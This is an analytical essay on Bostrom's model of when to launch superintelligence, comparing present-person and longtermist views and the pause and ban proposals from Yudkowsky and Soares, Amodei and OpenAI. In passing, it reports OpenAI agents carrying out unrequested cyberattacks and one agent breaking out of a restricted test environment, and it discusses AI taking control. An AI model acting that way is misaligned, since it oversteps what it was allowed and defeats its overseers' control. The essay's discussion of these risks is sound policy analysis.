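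Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether later years are worth less. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the expected results are the same. The lottery would also produce extremely unequal outcomes, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

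The first part of this reply is correct, and the paper does not recommend any policy. The distinction between killing people and letting progress continue is less convincing, because someone who knowingly launches a system that will probably kill everyone is doing more than letting progress continue. The appeal to equality is also weak, because a launch that goes badly produces equality only by killing everyone. The critic also pointed out that the objection applies to Bostrom's more complicated models, some of which support launching at a risk of about 30%.

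The objection is to a feature of the present-person view. Jones acknowledges the same feature in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people do not regard the two as equally bad, and that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that the difference has an evolutionary explanation, since a population can replace members who die only if others survive.

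### Whether longer lives restore the agreement

If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, a longtermist might accept as large a gamble as someone who cares only about people alive today. Suppose humanity could settle space and create digital minds only with superintelligence. On the estimates in Greaves and MacAskill, a successful launch would then lead to 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, and never launching would lead to 10<sup>14</sup>. Someone who maximises expected future lives would launch at almost any risk, and might regard a permanent ban as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

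Jones found a milder version of this result. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't reduce mortality, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. If AI also halves mortality, more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk to more than 90%. That figure depends on the birth rate staying the same while fewer people die, so that the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is at most 50%.

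Both results assume that humanity has no later chance to get the same benefits. A longtermist who can wait has little reason to gamble now, as Bostrom himself argued in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". A safer launch decades later would secure almost the same future, although most people alive today can't wait that long.

When the risk is low, longer lives make AI safety more valuable to people alive today, but they do the same for anything else that keeps people alive until the treatments arrive. A child saved from malaria could also live for 1,400 years. Everyone who survives until a successful launch would have about the same number of years ahead, so a donor who counts years of life would reach the same answer as one who counts lives.

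For an immediate launch, the risk above which the $1 billion AI grant beats the nets therefore only halves, from 0.46% to 0.24%, although the average person's remaining years increase 35-fold. For a launch in fifty years it falls by more, from 4.1% to 0.73%, because people who are middle-aged or old by then would have as many years left as the children the nets had saved. A donor who puts the risk at 0.1% should still buy nets in either case, while a longtermist who expects a long future would still fund AI safety.

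Governments would move closer to the longtermist position than donors would. This is because a government weighs safety spending against ordinary consumption, which does not become 35 times as valuable when people live longer. At a 1% discount rate, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 3.3 times as much as 40 years. In the corrected version of Jones's spending model, that would lower the threshold for spending anything on behalf of people alive today from about 2.4% to roughly 0.7%.

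Longer lives also widen the disagreement about speed. If a successful launch would stop nearly all deaths, bringing it forward by 28 hours would save about 200,000 people, as many as spending $1 billion on malaria nets would save. At a catastrophe probability of 0.24%, removing the risk entirely would save about 20 million present lives in expectation, but that many people die in less than four months. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore refuse to delay the launch by four months, even to make it perfectly safe, whereas a longtermist would accept the delay.

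## Choosing a launch date for superintelligence

Besides launching superintelligence now or never, we could launch it later, once it is safer. Waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model weighs these two effects for people alive today. Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In his model, the best launch date for people alive today is then eight months away, while for a longtermist with the same expectations it could be 29 years away. Part of this gap comes from the death rate he assumes. With a more realistic rate, the best date for people alive today is about eight years away.

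### Calculating the best delay

Bostrom keeps the life expectancies of his now-or-never model, 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. These correspond to yearly death rates of 2.5% and about 0.07%. He adds the assumption that safety work reduces the catastrophe probability by the same fraction every year. The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

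*T* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub> × (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The rate of safety progress is *r*, which equals −ln(1 − *g*) if safety work removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

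For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the expression in brackets comes to 1.074. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or eight months.

The delay is short because deaths during the wait almost cancel out the gain in safety. In the first year, the probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 18%, so the chance of a successful launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of one in forty. But one person in forty dies during that year. Waiting the full eight months raises life expectancy only from 1,120 years to 1,121.

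The table gives the best delay for other starting points, recalculated from the formula.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once | 97% |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years | 69% |
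| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the figure given here is 31.4 years, which follows from the formula. Bostrom prints 14.3 years, the same number as in the neighbouring cell for an 80% risk. A commenter on the paper pointed out the discrepancy.

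The other numbers follow from the rule in the last column, which is that people alive today should wait until the risk falls to a certain level and then launch. That level depends on how fast safety work is progressing, not on the initial risk. The risk falls to that level within a year or two if progress is very fast, but if progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is better to accept a high risk. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

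The best delay depends little on whether successful superintelligence would bring 1,400 more years of life or a billion. In the 20% case, a billion years would shorten it from eight months to five. But if success brought only 60 more years, the best delay would be about 11 years, so the case for haste depends on superintelligence curing ageing.

### Impatience, caution and priority to the worst-off

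Bostrom then adds features of how people value their own futures. The next table shows how these affect the best delay when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life after success is twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
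| Discounting, life twice as good, and aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A higher discount rate makes the centuries after a successful launch less valuable, so people have less reason to hurry. But when life after success would be much better as well as longer, a higher rate can favour an earlier launch, because people want the improvement soon. With a 50% starting risk and no change in the quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life would be twice as good, the same increase shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

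With 3% yearly discounting and 10% yearly safety progress, an immediate launch can be best only if the risk is at most about 34%, however good life after the launch would be. Above that level, another year of safety work improves the chance of a good outcome by enough to outweigh the deaths during that year and the discounting from the delay.

Bostrom models risk aversion by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, at a rate from health economics research. This adds a year or two to most of the delays. The remaining risk at the best launch date is still substantial, at 18% to 21% in the bottom row of the table. The best delays would be longer if people are much more cautious than the health economics research implies.

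People would also disagree about the date. Someone with ten years left to live, facing a 10% chance of dying each year, gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 48% if the risk falls by 10% a year. Someone with 60 years left should wait four years if the risk starts at 20%. Bostrom expects old, sick, poor and unhappy people to benefit from an earlier date, because they have less to lose or cannot wait as long.

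He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If people with little time left count as badly off, this view favours an earlier launch. The younger populations of poor countries don't favour waiting, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

A prioritarian could instead regard the young as worse off, because they have had less life so far. Bostrom rejects this with an example in which a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The ten-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. The example is convincing for two people who would die at the same age, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old has as strong a claim as a child who might die at ten.

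The argument from priority also assumes that poor people would receive the treatments. One commenter thought it equally reasonable to assume that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. In that case average life expectancy would hardly change, and launching would not be worth any real risk to people in general. If a random tenth of humanity received 1,400-year lives and everyone else kept their 40 years, the best delay in the 20% case would be just under three years. For someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off, the right delay could be much longer, because the people left out would have shared the risk without benefiting.

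### Fast development followed by a pause

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers cannot yet study the system they most need to make safe. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until superintelligence is ready to launch and a deliberate pause after that. He expects progress to be fast at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, and then to slow as they run out of easier problems.

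In one of his scenarios, the first phase takes five years and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. During the pause, it removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause for people alive today is about four months, and the risk would be about 8% by the end of it. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and if the risk is 80%, it is three years.

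Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase. With a 20% risk today, it is best to skip the five years entirely, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. The risk at launch would be about 10% instead of 8%, but the launch would come four years earlier. This is the reasoning behind his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the risk today is 80%, the full five years of preparation are worth having. If the first phase would otherwise take twenty years, hurrying is best even if the risk today is 99%.

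These results depend on the assumed burst of progress, and Bostrom has no data on how large it would be. If the finished system were harder to understand than its predecessors, or if competition left no time for a pause, hurrying through the first phase would give up years of safety work for nothing. The slogan's call to pause is also harder to follow than its call to be swift, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to move quickly, while pausing requires the leading developer to hold back a finished product. Bostrom notes that the leader currently seems to be only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause without being overtaken.

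Developers could also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In a further model, the decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and learns from periodic tests. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five, but they still improve the decision. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that keep passing can be launched early. In both cases, the best plan is to let the launch date depend on the test results, which helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

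Death rates might change during the pause too. AI just short of superintelligence could help someone make new weapons, or it could speed up medical research. With an 80% risk today, the best pause in the five-year scenario falls from 3 years to 1.3 if the death rate doubles, and rises to 6.3 if it drops to the level expected after a successful launch.

### The longtermist date

Bostrom (2003) observed in *Astronomical waste* that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses a huge amount of potential welfare. But he concluded that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of surviving by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of civilisation, far more than a delay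 of a few decades would lose.

The essay's abstract adds that utilitarians with person-affecting views should accept "a modified version of this conclusion", since success must also come in time to benefit people now alive. Bostrom's later work gives this modification more weight. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology may save people alive today who would otherwise die within the century.

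A longtermist can't wait forever either, because something else might destroy humanity first. Damon Binder built a simple model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom cites. The aim in Binder's model is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a secure future. Humanity can fail to reach it in two ways, through a catastrophe during the wait or through a failed launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the background existential risk. If *b* is that background risk, the best delay is

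*T* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub> × (*b* + *r*) ÷ *b*]

This is almost the same formula as for people alive today, with the background existential risk replacing the death rate. It leaves out ordinary deaths because new generations can enjoy the future in place of the people who die.

If launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, safety work cuts that risk by 10% each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years. The launch risk would by then be just under 1%. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best delay is about eight years, and the launch risk would then be about 9%. Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply a background existential risk of about 0.03% a year, which would lengthen the best delay to about 40 years.

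The background risk also includes the possibility that someone else launches an unsafe superintelligence first. If careless rivals were close behind, the background risk could be far above 1% a year. In this example, a longtermist should launch immediately once it exceeds about 2.6%. Two longtermists could therefore disagree about the date by decades because only one of them expects other developers to wait.

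The next table compares several launch dates by both standards, using Bostrom's death rate and a background existential risk of 0.1% a year. The longtermist figures do not come from his paper.

| Launch date | Catastrophe probability at launch | Expected years of life for someone alive today | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
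| In 8 months | 19% | 1,121 | 81% |
| In 11 years | 6% | 1,006 | 93% |
| In 29 years | 1% | 692 | 96% |

People alive today would lose 38% of their expected years if the launch moved from the best date for them to the best date for the species. The third row shows a possible compromise. A commenter on the paper calculated that the best delay for someone willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations is 11 years. That delay would achieve about three-quarters of the improvement in humanity's chances that the full 29-year delay would bring.

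Faster safety research would do more than a compromise to bring the two launch dates together. If safety work removed 1% of the risk each year, people concerned only with the present generation should launch at once, while longtermists should wait 79 years. If it removed half of the risk each year, the delays would be 2.6 years and about seven years. If it removed 90%, they would be 1.3 and 2.7 years.

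In the five-year scenario of the two-phase model, a longtermist would keep the whole first phase and then pause for 6.3 years instead of four months, until only slow progress remained and the risk at launch was under 4%. Both groups would want a pause as soon as the system is ready, when a month of safety work achieves the most. They would disagree about how long it should last and whether to hurry beforehand.

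Binder pointed out that a new safety technique could increase existential risk. Governments and companies mostly care about their own survival, so they will tolerate more danger than is best for humanity, and the technique could make a launch acceptable to them while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose a leader discounts the future at 3% a year, expects no further safety progress and would launch at any risk below 44%. If a discovery lowers the risk from 60% to 40%, the leader launches, and humanity faces a 40% chance of extinction that it would otherwise have avoided. The problem is smaller when safety progress is steady, because the leader would eventually launch anyway and the discovery makes that launch safer.

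### How many people die during the wait

The short delays calculated for people alive today depend on a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high for the near future. At that rate, about 205 million people would die in the next twelve months, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of humanity. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, the best delay in the 20% case would be about 11 years instead of eight months.

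The death rate among people now alive starts low because many of them are young, and it rises as they age, so neither rate is right for the whole period. A constant 0.76% would mean that the average person has more than 130 years left, which is clearly false. Bostrom's 2.5% is roughly the average over their remaining lives, but the deaths that matter for a short delay are those in the next few years.

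A simple way to combine the two figures is to start the death rate at 0.76% and let it rise by just under 4% a year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. The best delay is then about eight years.

| Risk today | Present people, constant 2.5% death rate | Present people, death rate rising with age | Longtermist, 1% background risk | Longtermist, 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
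| 5% | At once | At once | At once | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8 years | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 15 years | 17 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18 years | 21 years | 42 years |

The correction brings the two views much closer when the background existential risk is high. At 1% a year, someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who cares about the species would choose nearly the same dates. People alive today could also die from a background risk that high, and allowing for this would make the first person's date somewhat earlier. Even at 0.1%, people alive today would lose about 20% of their expected years, rather than 38%, by waiting for the longtermist's date in the 20% case, and they would lose almost none under the 11-year compromise.

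At a 5% risk, the correction doesn't remove the disagreement. Launching at once is still best for present people, because waiting benefits them only if the risk is above about 6%. The longtermist with a low background risk would wait 16 years, which would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 1%. That reduction would save roughly 330 million present lives in expectation, but about 1.2 billion people now alive would die during the wait, and a successful launch might have saved most of them. No plausible death rate removes this disagreement, but doubts about radical life extension could, because people would lose much less by waiting if a successful launch would add only a few years to their lives.

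### Objections to the timing model

In the basic model in Bostrom's paper, the best launch date doesn't keep moving back, because the probability of catastrophe falls during the wait while the level of risk at which it is best to launch stays the same. One critic in the discussion of the paper suspected that the date would never arrive. If the average person always has 40 years left, and it is best to wait three years today, it might be best to wait three years again next year.

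A milder form of the problem appears when the model includes realistic aging. Today's population would do best to launch in about eight years, at a risk of about 8%. But many children will have been born by then, so repeating the calculation for everyone alive at that time gives a lower death rate and favors waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. If people keep revising the date in this way, the launch comes after about 11 years. Bostrom worries more about procrastination. Each set of leaders might prefer to launch a little later, especially if the people in charge are never very old or very ill.

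Another commenter proposed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during the wait could still benefit from a safe superintelligence. Bostrom replied that existing methods have a decent chance of already preserving people well enough, but that hardly anyone signs up. Cryonics therefore currently gives a few individuals a reason to be patient and does little for the other people who will die during a delay. For someone concerned with present lives, a campaign to make cryonics common might still be a better use of money than one to launch sooner.

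Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's whole approach, arguing that it measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks that if most people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, but his guess fits the reluctance to gamble that Bostrom describes. Haggstrom concedes that an advocate of Bostrom's approach could call such people confused about their own interests, but he considers that an especially dangerous kind of paternalism.

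Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. The paper doesn't discuss consent. When a forum critic complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. He added that the decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand. A majority could refuse a launch that would raise its own life expectancy, and on Haggstrom's view the launch would then be wrong whatever the date.

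Haggstrom's other complaint is about how people will use the paper, which Bostrom released in February 2026. Its conclusions favour early launches, but Bostrom can disown them by saying he was only exploring one moral perspective. Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations for later, and he has nightmares about policymakers taking the paper literally. In the forum discussion, Bostrom accepted that people might misuse the paper and told readers not to fixate on the numbers. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible position.

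Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the choice of moral view had settled the answer in advance. If only living people count and only AI can make them nearly immortal, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. He also thought the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on very small chances of immortality, probably ending in extinction long ago. Bostrom's now-or-never model supports this second argument. Under that model, a generation that saw a 1% chance of 1,400-year lives should have accepted a 25% risk of extinction, and three such gambles would have left humanity with a 42% chance of surviving. The timing model leads to less reckless choices because it allows for waiting while the odds improve, but it still assigns no value to later generations.

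Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared only about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on present consumption than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave large debts to their successors. Habryka answered that almost any politician would still call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people lived happily. Both descriptions seem accurate. Most people probably care a great deal about those now alive and somewhat about what comes after. In this model, even a modest concern for the future would move the launch date by years.

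## An open-ended ban or a wait of two to three months

Laws and treaties could delay superintelligence, though nobody can simply set its launch date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide prohibition with no end date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei opposes a general pause and suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. The short wait is easy to justify on either moral view unless the probability of catastrophe is only a few per cent. About two-thirds of people alive today would die before a fifty-year ban ended, so such a ban is far harder to justify by concern for them than by concern for the long-term future.

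### What each proposal would require

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out what governments might agree to if they came to believe this. Every member country would ban developing superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Members would also ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. They would report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in advance to a new international agency, which could stop those runs.

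Within 120 days, countries would move every large group of AI chips to sites that the agency monitors. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. If any country, including one outside the treaty, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its computing centres.

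Members would review the treaty every three years. The agency's council could change the training limits by majority vote, but any country could block an amendment to lift the prohibition itself. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, and the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A fuller version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades.

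Amodei's plan is a law that would require companies at or near the frontier of AI to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block the training or release of a model if its safety had not kept up with its abilities. During the waiting period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could substantially extend the wait.

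Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day version of the wait, during which safety researchers can still use a new model. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

### The people each proposal is meant to protect

The draft treaty's preamble warns of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The deaths would be reason enough for someone who cares only about people alive today to support the treaty, while the end of human endeavour also matters to a longtermist. Both reasons support the same policy because Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain. If they are right, launching superintelligence would give people alive today almost no chance of longer lives and humanity almost no chance of a future.

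Amodei's reasons for continuing to build AI mostly concern people alive now or soon to be born. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if democracies stopped, which could harm both present and future people.

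Two developments persuaded him to slow down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks they could learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

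Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Likewise, any delay is worthwhile only if people use it to lower the risk enough to make up for what they lose by waiting.

### How much safer a delay has to make the launch

Suppose a successful launch would end ordinary death at once. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 13 million people, or 0.16% of humanity, would die during a delay of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. When the probability of catastrophe is low, the delay benefits people alive today if it cuts that probability by more than about 0.16 percentage points. For a longtermist who puts background existential risk at 0.1% a year, the delay is worthwhile if the cut is more than about 0.02 points, which is the chance that something else ends humanity's prospects during the 75 days.

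The required cut is smaller when the catastrophe probability is high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. If *p* is the catastrophe probability today and *d* is the share of people who die during the wait, the wait is worthwhile for people alive today when it lowers *p* by more than

(1 − *p*) × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

For a longtermist, *d* is the chance that something else ends humanity's prospects during the wait. The table applies this rule to several delays, using a death rate that rises as today's population ages. For the two longest delays, it shows how high the starting risk would have to be for the wait to be worthwhile, even if waiting removed all of the danger.

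| Length of the wait | People now alive who die during it | Cut needed for people alive today | Cut needed for a longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 points | 0.004 points |
| 75 days | 13 million | 0.16 points | 0.02 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.1 points |
| 25 years | 2.2 billion | 27 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 years | 5.4 billion | 66 points | 4.9 points |

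If the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, 75 days of work lowers it by 0.43 percentage points. That is more than three times the 0.12 points needed to make the wait worthwhile for people alive today at that level of risk. If the risk is 5%, the same work lowers it by only 0.11 points, which is too little for people alive today but more than five times what a longtermist needs. At this rate of safety progress, the wait is worthwhile for people alive today if the risk is above about 7%, and for a longtermist if it is above about 1%.

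These results hold even if the cure for ageing comes years after launch. If it took ten more years to develop, launching 75 days later would still delay it by 75 days. But the results depend on superintelligence having a reasonable chance of producing a cure. If that chance were only 1%, people who count years of life would accept the wait for a cut in risk of about 0.04 points instead of 0.16, because those who died during the wait would have had little to gain from an earlier launch.

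A 75-day waiting period might also delay superintelligence by more than 75 days, because it would apply again to each much stronger model, or by less, because companies could keep using older models for research during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. If superintelligence also came 3.5 to 5 months later, 18 to 26 million people would die during the delay, which would have to cut risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for people alive today to break even.

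Lifland wants a longer waiting period. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to twelve weeks, which could be worthwhile on either view and still be much too short. At a 20% risk with safety improving by 10% a year, the best delay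 is about eight years for people alive today and 29 years for a longtermist with a low background risk.

### When a ban would be better

In its proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. Even a ban that removed all of that danger would have to end within about eleven years to benefit people alive today, because after that more than a tenth of them would have died waiting. A longtermist could accept a wait of about a century if the background existential risk were 0.1% a year, but only about eleven years if it were 1%.

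At much higher risks, a long ban can be worthwhile for people alive today. If launching now carried an 80% risk, a fifty-year ban would have to lower it by about 40 percentage points to benefit them, which steady safety progress could do. But a wait of about 18 years would be better for them, because most of the improvement would come early and far fewer people would die before the launch.

If disaster is nearly certain and no amount of research can change that, people alive today should want a permanent ban. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, the risk would have to be above 97%, or above 44% with a 3% discount rate.

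A longtermist who maximises expected future lives could reject a ban and launch even at a 99% risk, if no safer chance would ever come. Longtermists who support a ban usually expect research or better institutions to provide a safer chance later, and their argument depends mostly on that expectation.

Human enhancement is one way a long pause might make superintelligence safer. Although the draft treaty has no end date, Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses who could help humanity build it safely. If those people took 25 years to be born, grow up and finish the work, 2.2 billion people now alive would die in the meantime. Even if the team removed all the risk, the plan could benefit people alive today only if the risk of launching now were above 27%. A longtermist could support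 it at any risk above 2.5%. Existing adults might be able to use other enhancements sooner, which would make the plan more attractive to people alive today.

Better medicine could bring the two views closer together. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years might then be no worse for people alive today than waiting ten years would be now. About 9% of them would die during the wait instead of 66%, so a fifty-year ban could be worthwhile for them at a risk only slightly above 9%. The longtermist's threshold would stay at 4.9%. A reliable forecast of the medicine would already make waiting less harmful to people alive today, so they could support a longer pause before the medicine was available. A ban would therefore be easier to accept if it did not restrict medical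 AI, and the draft treaty allows the agency to exempt medical technology from its training limits by a two-thirds vote.

### Tools for slowing down and limits on capability

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a letter signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They think the world may need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter sets no date or length for a slowdown, though some signatories go further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, writes that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive.

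The letter's request is compatible with both moral views, because the ability to slow down causes few deaths until somebody uses it. The views could diverge later. If safety improves by 10% a year and the risk falls to 4%, someone who cares only about people alive today would want to end the slowdown, while a longtermist would want to continue it.

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman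 and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The proposal could therefore mean a delay of months or a ban of decades, depending on how much proof of safety each step required. After one of its agents broke out of a restricted test environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, and it says this hurt its competitive position. It wants common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

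Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. On the present-person view, keeping this promise could do harm, because many people alive today might be better off if a superintelligence took control but kept everyone healthy for centuries than if nobody had built it. A longtermist has more reason to keep the promise, because a loss of control could be permanent. OpenAI's own reason is that people should keep their freedom and agency, which many value apart from any effect on how long they live.

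### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would make the eventual launch more dangerous, which is bad on both views. Research might move to secret projects or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift it into the military, where fewer outsiders would see it. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would achieve more. Badly designed rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork.

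If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance in a dangerous burst when the pause ended. Suppose a one-year pause lowered the risk from 20% to 18%, but the burst raised it again. The pause would stop being worthwhile for people alive today if the burst added about 1.4 percentage points, and for a longtermist if it added about 1.9. To prevent such a burst, the draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms and chips as well as training, but that makes it much more intrusive than Amodei's plan.

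Other harms fall mainly on people alive today. A pause could cause a recession, delay useful products and leave people exposed to diseases and weapons that better AI might have helped to control. Enforcing the treaty could also start a war. If military strikes on computing centres added a 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people, the expected loss would be 50 million lives. For people alive today, that is as bad as raising the chance of extinction by 0.6 percentage points. On Ord's estimates, only about one such war in fifty would lead to an existential catastrophe, so for a longtermist the added risk is about 0.02 percentage points.

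Permanently abandoning superintelligence matters on both views. For someone who cares only about people alive today, a fifty-year ban has most of the same effect, but for a longtermist, almost the whole value of the future could depend on whether the ban ever ends.

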